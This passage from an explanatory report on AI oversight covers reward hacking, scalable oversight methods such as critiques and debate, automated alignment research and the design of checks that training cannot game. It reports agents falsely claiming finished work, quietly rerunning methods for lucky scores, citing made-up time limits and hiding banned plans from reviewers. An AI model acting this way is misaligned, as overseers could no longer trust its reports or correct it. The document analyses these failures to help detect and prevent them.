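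This suggests that the expectation of a grade partly shaped how the model presented its work. The patterns were weaker in real use inside the company, so habits from training may carry over only in part. Researchers also weakened the patterns by making training tasks look more like real use, but the effect was modest, so other causes must contribute. Because the experiment did not measure whether the declarations were false, it supports Greenblatt's hypothesis about appearances more than it explains false claims of completion.

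Fable's remark about fishing for better checkpoints is unusually direct evidence of reward hacking because it gives the reason for the reruns. It does not explain why the final report barely mentioned the reruns. Owen and Bye leave open whether the behavior reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a test in which the model saw a patient's own guess at a diagnosis. The model discussed the guess warily and did not visibly cite it as evidence, yet the guess made it more likely to choose that diagnosis. Written reasoning could also leave out the reason for a misleading report.

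Models can also produce arguments that justify what training has rewarded. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small model to follow a set of rules, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model argued in its reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the same model without the training on rules. Greenblatt's agents similarly justified stopping early by citing time limits that did not exist. Such excuses fall somewhere between honest mistakes and deliberate deception, and it is unclear whether the models believe them in any sense.

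### Where intent changes the remedy

Wen and colleagues distinguish between unintended misleading behavior, which emerges from ordinary training, and misleading behavior that researchers deliberately induce. This distinction concerns the developers' intentions rather than the model's.

Errors can survive review regardless of the model's intentions. Suppose agents complete 70 of 100 tasks and skip part of the other 30, and they admit the gap in half of those 30 reports. A reviewer who reads only the reports sends back the 15 with admitted gaps and accepts the other 85. About 18% of the accepted work (15 of 85) is then incomplete, with no mention of this in the reports. If the developer trains a new model on the accepted reports, none of those examples will show an agent admitting a gap.

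The result is the same whether the 15 silent agents were mistaken, careless or deceptive. Incomplete work passes review only if the report leaves out the gap, so the review discourages candor, much like a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". A reviewer who accepted honest partial work, or at least scored it above concealed partial work, would weaken the incentive to hide gaps.

The cause matters more for fixing the problem. An agent that makes honest mistakes needs better information or more ability, while one that guesses may only need to show the result of a check beside each claim. If the cause is habit or reward hacking, developers have to change what training rewards, and instructions or stated principles may not be enough. When Khursheed and colleagues trained models on rules that included a ban on gaming evaluations, then rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models still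 learned to cheat.

Asking the agent directly is an easy precaution against habits and careless omissions, but would be of little use against deliberate deception. A deceptive agent could also alter its logs, write notes to mislead a reviewer, or behave well whenever it suspected a test, so the reviewer would need evidence that the agent could not influence.

Direct questions could also become less useful if developers trained models on the answers, since models can easily learn to say "yes, I finished everything." Greenblatt noticed a milder version of this problem with reviewers. When an automated system used regular reviews to choose its next task, even separate reviewers seemed to get worse at judging the project's quality. In the cases where his agents' problems were worst, his tailored prompts and reviews solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

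## What this means for overseeing work people cannot judge

Greenblatt could try his agent's program and discover that it did not work. Some AI work cannot be tested this way, or cannot be tested safely. A business owner who asks a chatbot for a legal opinion may not learn for years whether it was sound, and a developer has to decide whether a new model is safe before releasing it.

Scalable oversight means methods intended to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. Researchers usually picture a weak judge they trust, such as a person or a small model, and a stronger model they do not trust. The judge gets extra evidence, such as a list of suspected faults or an argument against the model's answer. But that evidence normally comes from a model too, often one trained to convince judges, so it helps only if it is easier to judge than the work itself.

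### Whether checking is easier than doing

Many people expect checking work to be easier than doing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives two examples: a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and a website like Instagram takes engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. The website example depends on what "works" means, because a visitor can see that the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords.

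In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth disputes the general rule that checking work is easier than producing it. He traces the rule to a class of problems called NP. It is no surprise that checking is easier than solving in NP, because the class is defined, roughly, as the problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

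One commenter replied that a customer does not have to judge every possible program. If it is unclear whether a program halts, the customer can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Wentworth answered that this fails when the supplier is looking for programs that fool the customer, because the customer won't send back a program that seems fine. Training on approval can also produce work that fools the person judging it, even without a hostile supplier.

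The commenter agreed that a defender has to cover every place where an attacker might hide a fault, but was more hopeful because a security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody points to it, even though it is very hard to establish that a large program has none. People could therefore have AI systems search for faults and judge only the faults they report. The commenter asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to confirm even after it is pointed out. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is weak evidence, since people would seldom notice such holes even if they were common. The commenter suggested looking at cases where the truth can be checked. For example, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody can follow their explanation. The commenter had also looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious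 code, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognize once explained.

Another participant objected that confirming faults one at a time never shows that none are left. Once a programmer has fixed everything an AI reports, the AI will report nothing more, and the programmer must then decide how strongly that suggests the program is free of faults. Each side seems right about a different task. Confirming one alleged fault is usually easier than finding it, but ruling out every fault can be harder than writing the program.

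The commenter argued that a "meaningful probability of being caught" is enough for delegating work. Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed half the time, and each success earns 1 point. A fake also earns 1 point unless an audit catches it, which happens 30% of the time. Without a penalty, faking earns 0.7 points on average and honest work earns 0.5, so training favors faking. If a caught fake loses 2 points, faking earns only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average, and training favors honest work even though most fakes still go uncaught.

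This works only if the audit has a fair chance of catching every kind of fake the model can produce. An audit that catches all fakes of one kind and none of another might also catch 30% overall, but training would then favor the kind it misses. The argument also assumes that a few undetected fakes do little harm. Wentworth pointed out that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing a problem meant a death sentence, and the commenter replied that nobody would be competent to write them either.

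In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that this question accounts for most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who did early work on training models from human preferences. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate almost anything, including AI safety research.

### Critiques that point to a flaw

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a second model can help people check code. People are not good at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but if the second model points to a possible bug, they only have to decide whether it is real.

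In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques of summaries helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted. In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

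Current models are far better at finding bugs, but using them as critics still has two weaknesses. When a critic misses a flaw, a reviewer may assume the work is sound. If developers train the critic on people's ratings of its critiques, they also reward it for describing faults that merely sound serious.

To test whether a critic has found the real flaw, researchers need answers in which experts have already marked the errors. FindTheFlaws, a collection published by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues in 2025, contains long answers to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either confirmed that each answer was correct or identified its errors. On some of the material, experts did better than the best models of the time.

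### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, because the opponent can point the judge to the weakest step in the argument for it.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story and quote from it. The judges saw only the debate, in which the system marked genuine quotations. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

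That baseline is easy to beat. A tougher one is consultancy, in which a single model argues for a single answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, note that debate has beaten consultancy in experiments where the consultant argued for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would be right half the time. But a model in ordinary use argues for the answer it has chosen ("open consultancy"), so a judge who always trusts a model with 75% accuracy will be right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues know of no public test in which human judges using a scalable oversight method have beaten open consultancy with a frontier model as the consultant.

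In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could talk to it and 73% for people who also saw a model-written argument for each option. The arguments therefore gave no advantage over trusting the model, although a single round of arguments is a much weaker method than a full debate.

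But accuracy is a misleading measure of oversight. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 75 right. A judge who accepts every answer is 75% accurate but catches none of the 25 errors. A judge who catches 10 errors and wrongly rejects 12 right answers is only 73% accurate but is more useful for training. Youden's index, the measure *J* used earlier for faulty verifiers, is 0 for the first judge and 0.24 for the second.

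Debate also has a theoretical weakness, the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many plausible steps that nobody, including the honest opponent, can find the faulty one. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, an opponent who has to guess which one to challenge will pick the faulty step 0.1% of the time. The judge can't just distrust long arguments either, because a sound one may need as many steps.

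In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. If the estimator gives each of 1,000 independent steps a probability of 99.9%, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without identifying the faulty step, which the opponent had to find in earlier versions of debate. The prover can challenge the estimates.

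An honest debater can provably win this game without needing far more computation than a dishonest one if the conclusion is stable, meaning roughly that it does not depend on very small changes in the estimates. Many useful arguments may meet this condition, but a developer cannot tell from the proof which ones do.

### Splitting the task and making answers checkable

Debate can split a hard judgment into easier ones. A developer can also do this directly, by having models divide a task into parts, having people judge the parts, and combining the verdicts. This is attractive for a report or program too long for any reviewer to hold in mind at once.

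When a task is split into parts, the parts can still be hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how much can be learned about one model from an experiment on another. This question is narrower than whether the first model is safe, but experts may still disagree about it. Splitting the task helps as long as people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often they do in alignment research. Someone also has to combine the verdicts, which is difficult if the same hidden mistake affects several of them.

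Developers can also train the model itself to give answers that a weaker judge can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was right, and a larger model to write either correct solutions that the verifier accepted or wrong solutions that fooled it. After several rounds, the verifier was harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the solutions the larger model wrote when its task was to solve the problem correctly.

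But the same people got worse at judging the solutions written to deceive. Training against a checker, even one that kept improving, had produced more convincing errors. The researchers also needed an answer key to know which solutions to reward in each role. Researchers could train on problems with known answers and hope the clear style carries over to problems without them, but they would be relying on the style being honest there too.

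### Help that adds only deference

Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. This looked like evidence that people can get good answers from an unreliable model by questioning it.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for part of the result. On MMLU, a set of factual exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. This pattern would be expected if people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

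To illustrate how well this could work, suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, while a model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly.

| Strategy | Right answers out of 100 | Model errors caught where the person does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55 | Does not apply |
| Model alone | 70 | 0 of 18 |
| Person answers when sure, otherwise defers | 82 | 0 of 18 |

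The team beats the model by 12 points, even though the person never evaluates the model's answers. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the team gets 97 right. The three remaining errors are all on questions the person can't judge, and those are the errors oversight was needed to catch.

The reanalysis does not rule out that questioning helped, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people used. On questions about QuALITY stories, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. People had only five minutes for each of these questions and could not read the whole story, so they would rarely have known the answer without help.

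In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received six research suggestions, which the model had written to help people check its answer.

The suggestions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time and people who did not were right 74% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Neither group did better than the model, which was right on 75% of the questions. In the first of two waves of participants, the people with suggestions did slightly worse. Experts looked at the suggestions for the 12 questions the model got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right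 answer.

More worryingly, participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Many seem to have treated finding no contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

A search that finds no contradiction is strong evidence for an answer only if it would probably have found a contradiction had there been one. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a non-expert's search seems to contradict 20% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the search finds no contradiction, the probability that the answer is right rises only from 75% to 78%.

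The models in these experiments are very old, the judges were not experts, and Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, so the results are no reason to give up on debate or critiques. They suggest that trials of any oversight method should compare it with simply trusting the model, and report how many of the model's errors the judges caught.

### Bowkis and colleagues' argument

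Some developers hope to have AI agents do much of the research needed to make more capable AI safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could fail disastrously even if no agent is sabotaging the work, because a wrong safety estimate could still be convincing. In their scenario, agents and researchers study the next generation of a model together and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its successor.

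Experts' judgments on fuzzy tasks can be systematically mistaken. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models trained to misbehave, and have to judge what the results imply about the powerful model. Scientists have made such judgments badly before. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, without good evidence that it existed.

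Their next premise is that errors in agents' research will be harder to find than those in human research. One reason is the optimization pressure from training on human approval. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing to the model under study that it is being tested. And agents can produce so much research that people have to review it in a hurry. The experiments on misled human raters somewhat support this premise, though less than they first seemed to.

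Another premise is that the evidence will be correlated. Agents or reviewers have biases in common, and research papers share methods and assumptions. A set of papers can therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks, even if the uncertainty reported in each paper is correct.

Finally, in most sciences, later results expose errors, as happened with the aether. But a developer who relies on an overoptimistic safety estimate may deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. This difference matters less if serious misalignment first appears in weaker or milder forms. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. If that continues, developers will get some warning, but they may not if a more capable model can recognize the tests and pass them.

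### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give no figures for their example of ten papers that share a doubtful assumption, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and each paper reports no sign of it. All ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has an 80% chance of being right. If the theory is right, a paper is a third as likely to find nothing when the model is scheming as when it is not. If it is wrong, a paper is equally likely to find nothing either way.

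For one paper, the result "no sign of scheming" is therefore

0.8 × ⅓ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.467

times as likely if the model is scheming as if it is not. The odds of scheming start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and fall to 0.25 × 0.467 = 0.117, which is a probability of 10.4%.

If ten papers rely on ten separate theories, each multiplies the odds by 0.467. If all ten rely on the same theory, the factor for the whole set is

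0.8 × (⅓)^10 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.200

| Papers finding no sign of scheming | Risk if each relies on a separate theory | Risk if all rely on the same theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.55% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.012% | 4.8% |

A developer who treated the ten papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 400. No paper contains a mistake, so reviewing them one by one would not reveal the problem. Writing more papers of the same kind would not help either, because the risk can't fall below 4.8% while there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong. A single study that raised confidence in the theory from 80% to 98% would reduce the risk to about 0.5%.

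This remedy requires someone to notice the shared assumption, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some shared assumptions to go unnoticed. A few key papers picked out by an agent would be easier to combine, but the developer would then depend on the agent's choice. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could examine closely. The condensed version would be good if another agent could use it to predict the original research's conclusions.

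Debate in its usual form does not solve the problem, because it treats a claim as a chain of deductions. A safety estimate instead combines uncertain findings whose errors may be correlated. The 37% in the prover-estimator example also depended on the steps being independent.

Developers could also train agents on tasks that are easy to check and hope the skill carries over to tasks that are hard to check. An agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn their faults, and nobody would know without a good way to judge its new designs.

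### What agents have managed so far

The best evidence for optimism comes from failures that researchers can measure. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways to train a model without correct labels so that it performed as well as one trained with them. They closed 97% of the performance gap for about $18,000.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking. The agents proposed and tested training methods, and saw scores on three to five benchmarks for each problem. The best methods improved results on all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always improved results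 in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over.

The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores, so the optimizer's curse applies. Still, giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

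Chen and colleagues tried to make the agents' work easy to check. Before each experiment, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change later. A separate model compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that did not match. Later monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Only one reached the top three for its problem, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked. In eight attempts, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. These figures exclude any cheating that the monitor missed.

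In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. This is close to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which each generation helps to align the next. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the agent was choosing its data to improve the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

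These results show that agents can already do a useful part of alignment research under checks that people designed in advance. They don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument concerns tasks without reliable measures, and Chen and colleagues say the same. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the rest researchers can turn into measurable problems. Chen and colleagues propose a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks. But people can't build a benchmark for a failure they haven't thought of, and judging whether a benchmark measures the right thing is itself a fuzzy task.

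Agents seem much weaker at fuzzy tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The experts' estimated agreement with one another was only 53% at first. It rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and the team kept only the judgments the experts felt strongly about. To get a usable test, the team then selected 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. Estimated agreement on these pairs was 77%.

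The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The margin of error is about 10 points either way because there were so few pairs of proposals, and almost all the models had scores compatible with guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents, so skill at carrying out tasks does not seem to guarantee good judgment about which research is worth doing.

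*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have succeeded, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. But the experts' disagreement with each other supports the first premise of Bowkis and colleagues, because a developer who trained a model on one researcher's verdicts would often be training it against another's.

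*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with papers that people published later. In blind ratings, experts put the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. We would expect this pattern if models learn to make research look good before they learn to do it well. But the result doesn't show that training on approval caused it, and the models were held to a high standard because the human work had already been good enough to publish.

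Bowkis and colleagues suggest two more direct tests. One is to give non-experts work that an expert can judge, and see whether a method brings their verdicts closer to the expert's. The other is to have one team tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team look for them with AI help. This would show which kinds of planted errors get past review, although training may leave behind other kinds.

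## Designing checks that plausibility alone cannot pass

A check can catch most errors in any fixed set of outputs, planted or not, and still fail once developers train a model to pass it. A check is robust to plausibility if its false-accept rate stays low on outputs from a model optimized to pass it.

A check's robustness depends on the model being tested as well as the check itself. As Rajan found with coding tests, a newer model can exploit gaps that an older one missed. Anyone who calls a check robust should name the model it was tested against and state how many attempts the model had.

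### Why accuracy before training predicts so little

Suppose a developer has to choose between two verifiers. One accepts a random 10% of wrong outputs. The other accepts any output that contains a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of wrong outputs before training.

| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 10% | 10% |
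| Accepts a phrase | 1% | Up to 100% |

A test before training would favor the second verifier by a factor of ten. But its error is exploitable, so training can reverse the ranking.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set predicts large differences in training results, but it is much less useful for predicting smaller ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In one experiment they describe, a verifier that was far more accurate than a common answer-matching program improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another, a judge with a checklist trained better models than specialized reward models did, although it was less accurate.

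Zhang found a measurement that took little compute and predicted more. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The exercises with the most such programs were largely the ones where training later rewarded programs that failed the extra tests (rank correlation 0.80). This worked because the model kept making the kinds of mistakes it had made from the start. The audit could not reveal a trick that a model first produced during training, and Zhang treats it as a measure of exposure rather than of final damage.

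Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the verifier's false accepts and false rejects on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. If the verifier is itself a model, they also recommend deliberately trying to fool it.

### Evidence the producer cannot invent

A language model can easily write a plausible reference. If it also has to supply a link and the exact supporting passage, a program can open the source and search for the passage. An invented passage will fail this check because the model can't add it to a published article. If the passage is there, a reader only has to judge whether it supports the claim. For a claim about data, the model can supply its code, and a program can rerun the analysis from the raw data. An agent's report can be checked against a log that the agent cannot edit.

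These requirements prevent a model from inventing evidence but not from misusing it. A genuine passage can mislead if the next sentence in the source reverses it. A rerun repeats any mistake in the analysis, and it doesn't show how many other analyses the model tried first. The requirements are also sometimes impractical, because some articles are behind paywalls, some data is confidential and some computations take weeks.

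The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have changed what they ask of authors for similar reasons. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. A good paper is therefore no longer fairly strong evidence that its authors can explain it.

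Each submission to STOC 2027 needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes about the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to give the talk and appear on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to generate the presentation, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The conference also limits each author to five submissions, names the authors and posts every paper publicly. Everyone, including reviewers, may use language models.

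A video is evidence about the author rather than the proof. Somebody can explain a wrong proof well, or rehearse a script without understanding it. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, contains 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every 25-minute video once would take 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, so they may matter mostly as a deterrent and as extra evidence in doubtful cases. The committee calls all the new rules experiments.

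### Proofs and the statements they prove

The best check tests the desired property itself. A machine-checked proof comes closest to this, provided that the formal statement matches the intended meaning. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such mismatches in the five Lean benchmarks mentioned earlier, which exist in 13 overlapping versions with about 10,300 statements in total.

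Some mismatches come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean evaluates both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without causing an error message. Other mismatches come from careless translation. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the formal version left out the second part, so a system could get full credit for half the problem. Another statement contained contradictory assumptions, which made its proof trivial because anything follows from a contradiction.

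Most of the audit's 4,833 findings are warnings about risky patterns, and some are harmless. A program could certify that the statement was defective for 398 findings. Half of those come from one benchmark, whose files contained unproved statements that a prover could cite as established facts. The 13 versions overlap, so none of these counts is an error rate.

Faulty statements can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 statements with certified defects, and neither solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

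The checking software can also have faults. A bug in Lean, fixed in version 4.20.0, let one command report success without a verified proof, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug. The Lean community has released a stricter program for checking submitted proofs.

Provers can help find bad formal statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how the AI system Aristotle proved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal statement until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Before relying on a statement, people can have a prover search for a trivial proof, a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. These searches would miss a statement that is wrong but still difficult.

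Language models are less reliable at comparing a statement with the original problem. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. A mathematician still has to read the statement, but this is much less work than reading the proof, because a five-line statement may have a proof of several thousand lines.

### Examining a sample of what passed

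Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker, but people can still examine a random sample of the outputs that passed the cheap check to estimate how many errors remain in the rest. If a share *e* of the passing outputs is wrong, a sample of *n* contains no errors with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *e* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate when nobody finds an error in the sample.

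| Outputs examined without finding an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 10,000 outputs pass the cheap check and a deep check finds no errors in a sample of 300, the full set could still contain about 100 errors, or 1%. At five minutes per output, checking the sample would take 25 hours. The 1% upper bound assumes that the deep check finds every error. If it finds only half of them, the upper bound is 2%.

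An average error rate can also hide a high error rate on the hardest tasks. If outputs from these tasks make up 5% of the passing outputs, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 is compatible with an error rate of up to 18% on the hardest tasks. It is safer to draw a separate sample from the tasks where errors are most likely or would do the most damage. The sample should also be unpredictable, or a model could learn to avoid errors only in the outputs that people will examine.

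An audit can cost very little when a computer can run the work being checked. Rajan's audit of coding attempts from Open-SWE-Traces cost $2.51 and found that 9 of 384 rewarded patches were wrong, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 4.4% for the error rate. Rajan considers the rate a lower bound. In two of the nine cases, the tests covered only unrelated changes, so a patch could ignore the reported problem and still earn the reward.

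### Planting known errors

A reviewer's verdicts do not show how many errors the reviewer missed. To estimate that, people can plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewer finds. Suppose a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors and also 12 real ones. If the reviewer is equally good at finding both kinds, the 12 are 80% of the real errors, so there were 15 in total and three remain.

Real errors are usually harder to find than planted ones because they have already survived earlier checks. Suppose half of the errors in fresh work are easy, with a 95% chance that any reviewer finds each one, and the other half are hard, with a 20% chance. A reviewer would find 57.5% of a planted set with this mix. But if the work has already been through one such review, 2.5 easy errors and 40 hard ones remain of every 100 original errors, and a second reviewer of equal ability would find only 24%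 of them.

Training on human approval could widen this gap, since it may remove the errors that people notice. The estimate of three remaining errors is therefore probably too low. If the reviewer finds 40% of the real errors, the 12 found imply a total of 30, with 18 still in the work.

Planted errors are most informative when the check misses them, as some science graders did with Rajan's corrupted results. A perfect catch rate is harder to interpret. People can make the test more realistic by reusing errors that earlier deep checks found in work that had passed. They can also have a model write errors meant to escape the reviewer. Somebody must record every planted error and remove them all afterwards.

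Testing a check on cases with known results can also reveal that it has stopped working. One of Rajan's own scripts silently dropped the parts of a patch that did not fit the program and tested the rest. Running it on a few such patches with known results could have exposed this.

### Keeping one check in reserve

Developers can keep one check out of both training and output selection, so the model has no opportunity to learn that check's particular mistakes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an agent audited training runs without seeing the judge that had supplied the rewards. It flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited the judge.

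A check held in reserve gradually loses its value as people act on its results. Suppose a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing it by luck. If a developer discards each version that fails and tests another, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five flawed versions will pass. The developer has then used the reserved check to select a model, even though nobody trained a model on it. Developers can slow this loss by running the check rarely and replacing it after it has influenced a few decisions.

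Developers also lose something when they keep a check out of training, because the most accurate check would often make the best training reward. A developer who can afford only one good check must choose between using it to improve the model and using it to get a better estimate of how good the model is.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Two checks that each miss 10% of errors can together miss anywhere from none to 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first missed, and 1% of the errors survive both. If the second misses four fifths of what the first missed, 8% survive. The second check is then hardly worth running, even though it catches 90% of errors on its own.

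The second check should therefore be judged by how often it misses errors that passed the first. A thorough audit of outputs that passed the first check supplies the errors needed for this test.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for the nine LLM judges mentioned earlier, which came from seven developers. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is approximately

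*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. With this correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent errors would have made that rate about 0.02%. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy helped very little, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

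Using different developers' models was not enough to make the judges independent. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike. The nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. This suggests that the overlap isn't due only to ambiguous items, which could make any set of judges disagree with the majority label together. The models date mostly from 2025 and the tasks were simple classifications, so the figure may differ for current models that review code or research.

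Checks of different kinds should be less likely to miss the same errors than several language models reading the same text. Running the code can catch a mistake that looks fine on the page, and a reader can notice that the tests cover the wrong feature. Requiring outputs to pass every check can also reject more correct ones. If two checks each reject 5% of correct outputs, together they could reject up to 10%.

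### Credit for admitting failure

The principles so far make errors easier to find. Another approach is to make hiding errors less rewarding by giving credit for admitting failure. The scoring rule for "I don't know" does this for questions, and the same idea works for longer tasks.

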